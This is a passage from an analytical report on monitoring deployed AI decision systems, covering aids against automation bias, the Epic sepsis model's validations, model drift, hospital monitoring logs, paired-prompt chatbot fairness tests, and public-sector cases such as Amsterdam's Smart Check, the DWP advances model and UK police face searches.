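Warnings are the simplest aid, and the AI Act relies on something similar when it requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In the Commission's experiment, professionals who used the generic AI were warned beforehand that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, while those who used the fair AI were told that it would not. They also saw how much weight each AI gave to gender and nationality. Yet they followed both AIs equally. This result is discouraging for the Act's approach, although it is not an exact test because the warning concerned the system's bias rather than the professionals' own tendency to over-rely on it.

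There is little evidence on the effects of training. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measured how quickly they linked race with social status, and some employers use tests of this kind in training on unconscious bias. Taking it first seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. But no comparison between individual conditions was statistically significant, and a five-minute test involves much less training than a course.

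Daish and colleagues tested a group-level display, which shows an overseer deciding a single case how the system treats different groups. In their experiment, 48 Americans without legal training decided whether to grant parole without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers generated both the recommendations and the charts artificially. Each participant's gap in accuracy between Black and White candidates averaged 27 points without AI, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the chart added. The researchers conclude that the chart made decisions fairer.

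This conclusion is doubtful, because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. A gap based on fewer decisions tends to be larger by chance. Someone who was right 60% of the time for both groups, as participants were on average, would show an expected gap of about 27 points after 8 decisions, 19 after 16 and 14 after 32. The different numbers of decisions alone would therefore reduce the gap by about 13 points, which is most of the reported improvement. Daish and colleagues write that they checked for this problem in a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect, which seems inconsistent with this calculation.

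They also report that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and half of the candidates reoffended, so at least 55% of all refusals combined must have been correct. The 45% figure therefore probably comes from how the average treated participants who rarely or never refused parole. A fair test of the display would give every condition the same number of decisions.

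Other aids are still proposals. Participants in the grading workshops sketched interfaces that sort answers by the AI's confidence, highlight the passages behind a mark, or remind people to take a break. Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers so that users would not feel obliged to grade each one. Faas and colleagues turned these ideas into 12 design considerations but did not test whether they help people find more errors. Sorting by confidence has a weakness, since it puts high-confidence errors last.

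EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers clear guidelines on when to override an AI and data on their own performance and possible biases. Both recommendations respond to interviews in which the professionals asked for guidance and complained that they never learned whether their decisions were right. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so guidelines may achieve little unless the employer makes fairness part of the job.

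None of these experiments tested alerts, such as those from individual-fairness monitors that flag two similar applicants with very different scores. An alert could raise sensitivity by giving overseers a comparison they would not otherwise have. It could also only lower their criterion, so that they reject more outputs, whether correct or incorrect. Either effect would increase the number of overrides.

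An organisation can tell these effects apart by planting outputs with known answers among the real ones, before and after it introduces the aid. Chen and colleagues recommend a version of this for AI overseers, tracking how often they reject work known to be good. About 80 planted errors are enough to estimate a 70% hit rate to within 10 points, and a similar number of sound outputs gives the false alarm rate at least as precisely. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and someone has to remove them before they affect an applicant or patient.

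## Measurements of deployed systems in medicine and of public chatbots

Tests with planted errors or replayed records measure how well a monitor or an overseer works when someone already knows the right answer. In daily use, nobody already knows it, and the patients, the records and the staff's habits can all change at the same time as the system's accuracy. Several hospitals have published measurements made under these conditions. Public chatbots have to be measured differently because they answer in free text.

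### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American company that makes software for patient records, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63. Guessing would score 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

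Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute, the Michigan team used diagnostic criteria from two US health agencies, while the developer's definition relied on sepsis-related treatment and care. The definition matters because the model also used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the treatment later counts as confirmation of the prediction. Such a model can do well against a treatment-based definition without giving the doctor any new information.

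Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations of the sepsis model's first version whose AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured the second version in live use at four American health systems, over 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version, which ran silently on the same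 patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84.

To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site to the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
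| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share caught if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

No single limit would suit all four sites. If Michigan used Emory's limit of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were less reliable than Oregon's. A smaller share of its flagged patients developed sepsis, largely because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

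The omitted patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that period, so excluding these patients is fair when testing the model as Epic intends it to work. A hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients the system will detect should include them in the test.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem with the outcome. Their criteria count a patient as having sepsis only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which would make the alert look correct and inflate the measured accuracy. The researchers take some reassurance from the overall sepsis rate, which did not change when the second version was introduced. But a steady rate could still hide a shift in diagnoses towards patients whom the system had flagged.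 Only the second version sent alerts during the study, so only its measured accuracy could be inflated in this way, and the comparison probably overstates its advantage over the first version somewhat.

The researchers also counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess severe illness). The AUC dropped only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, which is good evidence that the new version does more than copy doctors' suspicions. This analysis does not settle whether alerts influence the diagnosis, because an alert that prompts an order comes before it and is still counted.

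The study's fairness audit compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and no group departed from that pattern. The audit has the same weakness as the hospital algorithm that used cost as a measure of need, because its record of who had sepsis depends on who was treated. If doctors at some site failed to treat sepsis in one group, the records would list those patients as free of sepsis, and the model's failure to flag them would count as correct.

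### How models age

A model that works when a hospital installs it may not work a few years later. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, made the best-known attempt to measure this. They combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets and simulated thousands of deployments of each pair. Each time, they trained the model on a year of data, then tested it on data from a random later date and calculated:

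relative error = error at the later date ÷ error just after training

Model quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 pairs. Some models worsened gradually. Others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly, although a different model trained on the same data remained accurate. In others, the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew, which a chart of average error could easily fail to show.

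The 91% figure comes from simulated deployments, not systems in use, though it is often relevant to arguments for monitoring. Nobody retrained the models as they aged. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 airports, 11 share prices, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel, and none concerned a diagnosis. Share prices can climb well beyond anything in a year of training data, so the test was unusually hard for some of these models.

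*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) was also a simulation, but it was closer to medicine because it used replicas of commercial sepsis models. The AUC of one replica, which used the same inputs as Epic's model, fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade of hospital records. Gaube and colleagues cite Vela's study among their reasons for worrying about drift, along with a 2025 case study by van der Vorst and colleagues on detecting data drift in clinical models.

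The largest recent study concerns an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find high-risk patients. The algorithm estimates each veteran's chance of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) analysed 27.8 million yearly scores for 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2020. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, whom the study defined as high-risk, the share who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The algorithm produced an estimated 18,288 more false positives in the last year than in the first.

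Kolla and colleagues call this decline performance drift, but their figures suggest that the algorithm was about as good at finding sick veterans as before. Its true positive rate, the share of veterans who died or entered hospital that it had flagged, was 48% in both the first year and the last. But these outcomes became less common, falling from 3.8% of all veterans to 3.0%, and a rule that always flags a tenth of patients then flags more people who stay well. Even if the true positive rate had not changed at all, the share of correct flags would have dropped to about 14.4%, which accounts for nearly the whole decline.

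The cause of that change is less clear. Kolla and colleagues associate the drift with the COVID-19 pandemic, but the largest fall in the outcome rate, from 3.9% to 3.1%, appeared in the scores from December 2019. Outcomes for those scores ran only to March 2020, when the pandemic was just reaching American hospitals. Veterans may have been healthier that winter, they may have gone to hospitals outside the veterans' system, or the system may have recorded admissions differently. An overseer would need to know which explanation is right before deciding what to do, because retraining the algorithm would be the wrong response to a gap in the records.

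The algorithm went into use only in January 2019, and the researchers reconstructed its scores for every veteran in primary care, including hospital inpatients, whom the live system does not score.

### What hospitals found when they kept watching

Continuous monitoring can reveal problems that a yearly comparison would miss. Vanderbilt University Medical Center tracked two models in its live records system, one for readmission and one for suicidal behaviour, using the observed-to-expected ratio (the number of events that occurred divided by the number predicted). The two models drifted in different ways, according to *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare*, so the hospital could not have inferred one model's drift from the other's.

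*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed published results. It proposes a standard record for every use of a medical AI system, covering the system's inputs and output, what staff did and what happened to the patient. Four hospitals or hospital groups tried the record.

At the University Hospital of Bern, a model called BEACON calculates every five minutes how likely an intensive-care patient's circulation or breathing is to fail. Over about three months it scored 212 patients. Doctors complained that alarms often sounded just after patients arrived, and a later check of the log found that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. These early alarms were about as common for patients who remained stable as for those who later deteriorated, so the hospital stopped sending doctors alerts from that hour.

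The hospital also monitored the gap in accuracy between men and women with a CUSUM chart. For circulatory failure, the AUC was 0.87 for men and 0.81 for women over the whole period. In one 18-day stretch, the gap widened to 0.31 and the chart reached 0.231, crossing its alarm limit of 0.225, before falling back. Noori and colleagues concluded that the alarm probably reflected the small number of patients in each stretch.

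That is plausible, since the study included only 64 women, or roughly ten per stretch. But the chart could not have given a trustworthy answer either way, because its estimate of normal variation came from the first two stretches alone. With two values, the true variation could plausibly be anything from half the estimate to 30 times as large, so the alarm limit was close to arbitrary. This kind of chart also uses the initial gap as its baseline and triggers an alarm only if the gap widens. The overall difference of six points between men and women, which matters more to patients than one noisy stretch, would never have triggered one.

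BEACON had another fault that nobody at the bedside could see. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if their last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients who worry them less. A falling score could therefore mean that the data were out of date, but a doctor might take it as a sign of recovery. The developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found little of it, but their test left out the moments when measurements were missing, which is when the fault appears.

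The model's alarms may also change the data it depends on. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours after 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen moments without an alarm. They may have been responding to the alarm or have noticed the same deterioration independently. If the alarms do prompt tests, they will tend to look more accurate than they are, because BEACON's definition of circulatory failure requires a high lactate result, which only tested patients can have.

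At the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, researchers tested a model that used a finger sensor to warn of worsening tetanus in 15 patients. They sent its alerts to a study doctor who took no part in the patients' care. The staff who recorded each patient's condition did not know about the alerts, so the alerts could not influence the record. The model continued to raise alerts while patients were recovering, probably because its training data contained few recordings from recovery.

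The same trial gives a reason for caution in using clinicians' disagreement with alerts as an indicator of model error. For one patient, the study doctor dismissed or doubted five alerts that came in the six hours before staff recorded the most severe stage of the disease. A dashboard that treated rejected alerts as model errors would have included all five.

Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, logged 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss their appointments. The model's AUC was 0.646 overall and fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather, when patients also missed more appointments. Because the patients' behaviour had changed, retraining the model on data from ordinary days would not help. The group could add the weather forecast as an input or disregard the scores during storms.

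The model also overestimated no-shows by about 10 percentage points among patients whom staff had telephoned. The overestimate was about as large among patients with no recorded call, so calls that persuaded patients to attend cannot explain it. For evening appointments, the model underestimated no-shows, predicting 31.7% when 58.5% of patients were absent. Noori and colleagues point out that women's health appointments were unusually common in the evening. However, there were only 2,122 evening records, and a no-show rate three times the usual one could also mean that some clinics record evening visits differently.

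Researchers cannot re-examine a deployed tool's performance once the raw data are gone. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a trial that used CUSUM charts to detect when chest X-ray tools began to report a finding more or less often than expected. The platform kept its raw data for 30 days. At one site, the researchers extracted the data too late to reanalyse the quality of the images or the tools' outputs.

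### Grading answers in free text

A sepsis alert can be counted in a confusion matrix because sepsis either follows or doesn't, but a chatbot's cover letter has no such outcome to check it against. A partial substitute is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. The University of California San Diego did this with a language model that reads patients' records and answers 17 questions for a mandatory report on sepsis care. According to Noori and colleagues, pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was 100% on whether a patient was pregnant but 86.4% on whether there was an infection, a question that often requires interpreting a doctor's notes.

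When a model gives different answers to the same question, a person should check that question. Matching answers are weaker evidence, because a model can misread a note the same way every time.

To measure errors directly, an organisation can audit a random sample of answers against written criteria. A second language model can do the grading much more cheaply than people, but its own mistakes distort the result:

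measured error rate = true rate × share of bad answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good answers wrongly flagged

If 2% of a chatbot's answers are bad, and the grader catches 90% of these but also flags 3% of the good ones, the measured rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. If the true rate then doubles to 4%, the measured rate rises to 6.5%. The measured rate is too high, but it rises by nearly as many percentage points as the true rate, provided the grader stays the same and the questions stay similar. A small audit by people can correct the level, as with other estimators.

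### Paired prompts

Researchers test whether a chatbot treats two groups differently by submitting the same prompt twice and changing only a name or another sign of the user's group, since a single answer cannot show a difference in treatment. Economists had long tested employers in the same way. In a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, fictitious job applications with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names.

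OpenAI applied the method to ChatGPT, which can remember a user's name from earlier conversations. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, studied six of the company's models, using real users' prompts. The comparison for gender worked as follows:

1. Take the first message of a real conversation.
2. Generate one answer as if the user had a typically female name, such as Mary, and another as if the name were typically male, such as John.
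3. Ask a language model whether the difference between the answers reflects a harmful stereotype, for example if Mary is advised to become a nurse and John a doctor.
4. Subtract the rate of reversed stereotypes, in which John is advised to become the nurse.

The subtraction is necessary because a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently even when the name stays the same. This variation also makes small differences hard to measure. Suppose a grader finds 60 stereotypes and 50 reversed ones in 10,000 pairs. The net rate is 0.1%, but the margin of error is 0.2 percentage points, so the result could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 42,000 pairs.

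OpenAI had enough conversations to measure the rate of harmful gender stereotypes. The net rate was below 0.1% on random English prompts. It was higher on tasks that gave the chatbot more freedom, and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, was asked to write a story. All the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference between groups in the accuracy or clarity of answers. They also tested versions of four models from before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found biases roughly 3 to 12 times as large.

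These low rates depend on the grader's accuracy. Its ratings closely matched those of human raters for gender but less closely for race, so the finding that racial stereotypes were generally rarer is less certain. To protect users' privacy, human raters checked the grader only on conversations from two public collections, so the study's results assume that it was equally reliable on the private ones. Subtracting reversed stereotypes removes errors that are equally common in both directions, but it would not correct for a grader that detects familiar stereotypes more readily than reversed ones.

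A name is also only one way a chatbot might infer who is writing. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses bias related to writing style or choice of topic. If a chatbot gave simpler answers to people who made grammatical mistakes, swapping Mary for John would not reveal it. The method also covers only the first answer, because a different answer might have led the user to write something else next.

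Small changes in a prompt's wording can determine whether a chatbot treats users differently. One prompt asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's interpretation depended partly on the user's name, but replacing "5" with "some" removed the difference. An overseer who repeats a fixed list of prompts every month may therefore miss a bias that affects many similar requests. A large, changing sample of real prompts is much safer.

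Only OpenAI has such a sample, so outside researchers cannot repeat its calculation on the same conversations. However, the paper describes how the models receive stored user information so that others can run their own tests.

### A test from outside

Outsiders can more easily test chatbots on questions with known answers, such as where and when to vote. Suppose a nonprofit asks each of seven chatbots 100 such questions, and 12% of all the answers are wrong or outdated. If one chatbot gets 40% wrong, the other six average about 7%, so the overall rate doesn't show that one chatbot is much worse than the others.

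Results the nonprofit gets through a developer interface may not match what voters see, because the same model can answer differently on a company's website, where it may have extra instructions or a search tool. Asking the same questions in both places would show how much the answers differ.

Such a test measures how often the chatbots answer the testers' questions incorrectly. The share of voters the chatbots mislead could be higher or lower, depending on what voters ask and whether they check the answers elsewhere. A correct answer about voting can also become wrong even if the chatbot doesn't change, for instance when a court moves a deadline. Testers then have to update their answer key, or they will mark correct answers as errors.

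If a company changes its chatbot in response to the results, repeating the same questions would show whether it has corrected those errors. To find out whether the chatbot has become more reliable about voting in general, the testers would need questions the company has not seen.

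## Case reports: how failures in welfare, policing and student finance came to light

Public authorities use AI systems to choose whom to investigate, and a wrong choice can bring an innocent person a home visit, a late payment or a police inquiry. Official tests or the operators' own figures show the measured disparity between groups for a welfare model in Amsterdam, a British model for benefit advances and the face search in the UK's police database. The authorities responded to these results in very different ways. Other authorities, including the Dutch student finance agency, ran their systems for years without measuring this disparity.

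### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, a task staff had previously done by hand. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and documents through a records request. The city also ran the journalists' tests on data it could not legally release.

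The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, none of which was the applicant's gender, ethnic background or another protected characteristic. An application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The investigator could clear an innocent applicant, but only after investigating them.

The figures for the first version show how much depends on the choice of indicator.

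| First version of the model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53% | 35% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but on the last, its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. The measures conflict because the recorded outcome was more common in one group than in the other. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled as deserving investigation. Those labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation.

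The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Another practical advantage is that selective labels do not prevent anyone from calculating it, since it requires the true outcome only for flagged applicants, whom the city investigates anyway.

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who did not, and less weight to the others. This nearly closed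 the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

The City of Amsterdam said in its algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that the model judged applications better than a member of staff.

Neither claim held up in the pilot, in which the model screened all incoming applications from June to August 2023. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. The number of investigations mostly rose, but the chance that one would find something barely changed. The city shelved the model in late November.

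Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The score limit was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases deserved investigation while staff had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. That would explain the extra investigations but not their distribution. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the summer's applicants may have differed from earlier ones. Chance can't be ruled out either, because Lighthouse Reports gives the gaps without margins of error. The city would need roughly 150 to 200 wrongly flagged people of each sex to distinguish a 22% difference from chance. The model replaced the manual process completely, so the city had nothing to compare it with. If staff had continued to screen a random half of the applications, the city could have distinguished a change in the applicants from a fault in the model.

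### The British model for benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to predict which requests are fraudulent, and an employee reviews each high-risk request and approves or refuses it. Reviewers do not see the risk rating or know that the model made the referral, and they also receive a random sample of low-risk requests. These precautions make it harder for them simply to agree with the model.

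DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, compares how often the model referred people in each group and how often those referrals were correct. A referral counted as correct if the reviewer refused the advance. A value of 1 means that a group's rate equals the comparison group's.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
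|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The most striking figure, which compares referral rates for people aged 66 and over with those for people aged 35 to 44, matters least because only 0.1% of the requests came from the older group, most of whom cannot claim Universal Credit. However, it also implies that the model refers at most about 2% of people aged 35 to 44, since it cannot refer more than 100% of the older group.

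The result for non-UK nationals is more serious. The model referred them 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and those referrals were no more likely to be correct. The ratio is therefore at least 2.27 by Amsterdam's measure, which is needless investigations as a share of all applicants. For people aged 55 to 65, it is at least 2.80. Amsterdam had changed its model when the corresponding ratio for citizenship was 1.3.

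DWP's test instead treats a disparity as a good outcome if both measures move in the same direction, because the model then appears to follow the risk of fraud. DWP therefore counts couples as a success, since their referrals were rarer and less often correct. But the test considers only the direction of the two ratios, not their size. The model referred couples nearly as often as single claimants, and those referrals were only a quarter as likely to be correct. If half of the referrals for single claimants were correct, only 12% of those for couples would be.

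The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination". It decided to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, and to keep using it meanwhile. It argued that a human makes every decision and that referred requests that staff approve are delayed by a median of one day. A day's delay is a smaller harm than a home visit. But when a reviewer wrongly refuses a legitimate claimant, the case appears in the figures as a correct referral, so the worst mistakes cannot be found from the figures.

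The department also argued that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. Its financial benefits look modest. Schofield (2025), the department's top official, told Parliament in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. Staff had refused about 7,000 requests the model had flagged, while the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. Schofield credited the department's wider controls with preventing much more fraud indirectly.

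An internal DWP analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The public learned of it because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, made a freedom of information request. In *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, the charity objected that the department's annual report had said only that its results did not raise "any immediate concerns". A minister had also refused to publish the results of trials, arguing in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* that fraudsters could exploit them. After criticism from a parliamentary committee, the department agreed to publish its analysis of bias, and the full tables appeared in July 2025.

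In August 2026, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model without taking action. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that classified information satisfied the IMA that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". This gives little reassurance about outcomes, because other inputs can act as proxies for nationality. Amsterdam's first model did not use nationality either, yet it flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often. The IMA also relied on safeguards that it could not describe publicly, and its remit covers only some of the people DWP counts as non-UK nationals.

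DWP could investigate further with the random sample of low-risk requests it already collects, which shows how much fraud the model misses. Breaking this sample down by group would indicate whether fraud is more common in requests from non-UK nationals, or whether the model finds more fraud in those requests only because it flags them more often. The published fairness tables do not include this comparison, and the sample may be too small for some groups.

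### Face searches in the police database

British police can upload a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera, and compare it with about 19 million custody photographs. The software returns a list of possible matches. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews any match and is supposed to find other evidence before acting on it.

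The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software with 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and the user can set a threshold that the score must exceed. The laboratory measured how often a search found the right person when that person was in the database, and how often it returned someone else (a false match) when that person was not.

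| Threshold | Right person found | False match: White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women. At 0.70, the ratio dropped to about 5, but the gap widened from 10 percentage points to 57. Monitoring only the ratio would therefore suggest an improvement, even though far more Black women would be at risk of a false match. A strict threshold also has a drawback, because the software can miss the right person, and it did so more often for some groups than for others. At 0.90, it found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for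 White volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

The people at risk from a false match are those already in the database who resemble the person in the picture. The laboratory calculated the demographic mix of this group, assuming that the people searched for had the same mix as people arrested nationally. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top false matches, though they account for 1% of arrests.

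These rates don't transfer directly to police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, but crime-scene pictures often are not. The live database is also about 100 times as large, so each search has more chances to find a false match. And the laboratory did not test whether operators reject the false matches.

The authorities already knew about the disparity. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 had found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and their national council raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced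 a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

That fall does not show how much useful information the police lost, because only some of the missing matches were correct. The council's documents, as Wilding and Boffey quote them, describe only fewer matches and less useful results. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only 7 percentage points. The loss was probably larger with poor pictures. Forces could have measured the loss by counting the leads that later evidence confirmed, before and after the change.

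The Home Office and the police council have refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office states that searches at this threshold find the right person over 99% of the time when that person is in the database. If this figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 10% of the test searches for Black women gave a false match.

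The test results became public in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office had already bought a replacement algorithm, which it planned to test in early 2026. In the meantime, it relied on the human checks, reissued the training and guidance, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

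The inspectors reported in November 2026 that these checks were unreliable. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and in a few cases officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on matches, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face-comparison software, adds that forces did not always record their searches. They ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match.

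Wilding and Boffey note that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match. Because records are incomplete, the lack of reports is weak evidence that no wrongful arrests occurred. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out the government's plan, announced a few days before the inspection report, to create an independent watchdog for such technology.

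### Systems that nobody tested

For about a decade, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to choose which students to check for fraud. The students were receiving a higher grant for living away from their parents, and investigators visited their addresses. The profile gave higher scores to younger students, to those in vocational education and to those who lived near their parents. In June 2023, journalists who had asked lawyers about their clients reported that nearly all the accused students had a migration background. The Dutch government apologised in March 2024.

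DUO did not record students' origins, so it could not calculate selection rates by origin from its own files. But Statistics Netherlands had this information, and its totals later confirmed that DUO had selected students with a non-European migration background more often than others. DUO could have requested such totals in any earlier year.

Lighthouse Reports found the same omission elsewhere. Rotterdam admitted it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF said it had never audited its model for bias.

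### Whether monitoring would have shown the failures sooner

| Case | Who first measured the disparity | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | The city, before and during the pilot | Reweighted the data, then shelved the model |
| Benefit advances | The department, by February 2024 | Kept the model and decided to retrain it |
| Police face search | The Home Office, in 2022 | Raised the threshold in 2024, reversed this within about a month, and bought a replacement |
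| Dutch student grants | Outsiders, from 2023 | Had not measured it before the journalists' report |

Routine monitoring would have helped most in the Dutch student case, and probably in Rotterdam and France if those models were biased. A yearly comparison of selection rates would have been enough to prompt questions, but not to prove discrimination.

In Amsterdam, monitoring did expose the failure. More frequent checks during the pilot might have given a warning a few weeks earlier, but the smaller samples would have made a false alarm more likely.

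The British welfare department handles so many cases that a weekly indicator could have revealed a large disparity long before any annual analysis. Suppose that a fifth of its roughly 27,000 weekly requests come from non-UK nationals, and that the model refers 1% of UK nationals and 2.27% of the others. In an average week it would refer about 215 UK nationals and 122 non-UK nationals, and the difference in rates would be far too large to be chance. But the department had a result showing the disparity in early 2024 and continued to use the model, so an earlier alarm might have changed nothing.

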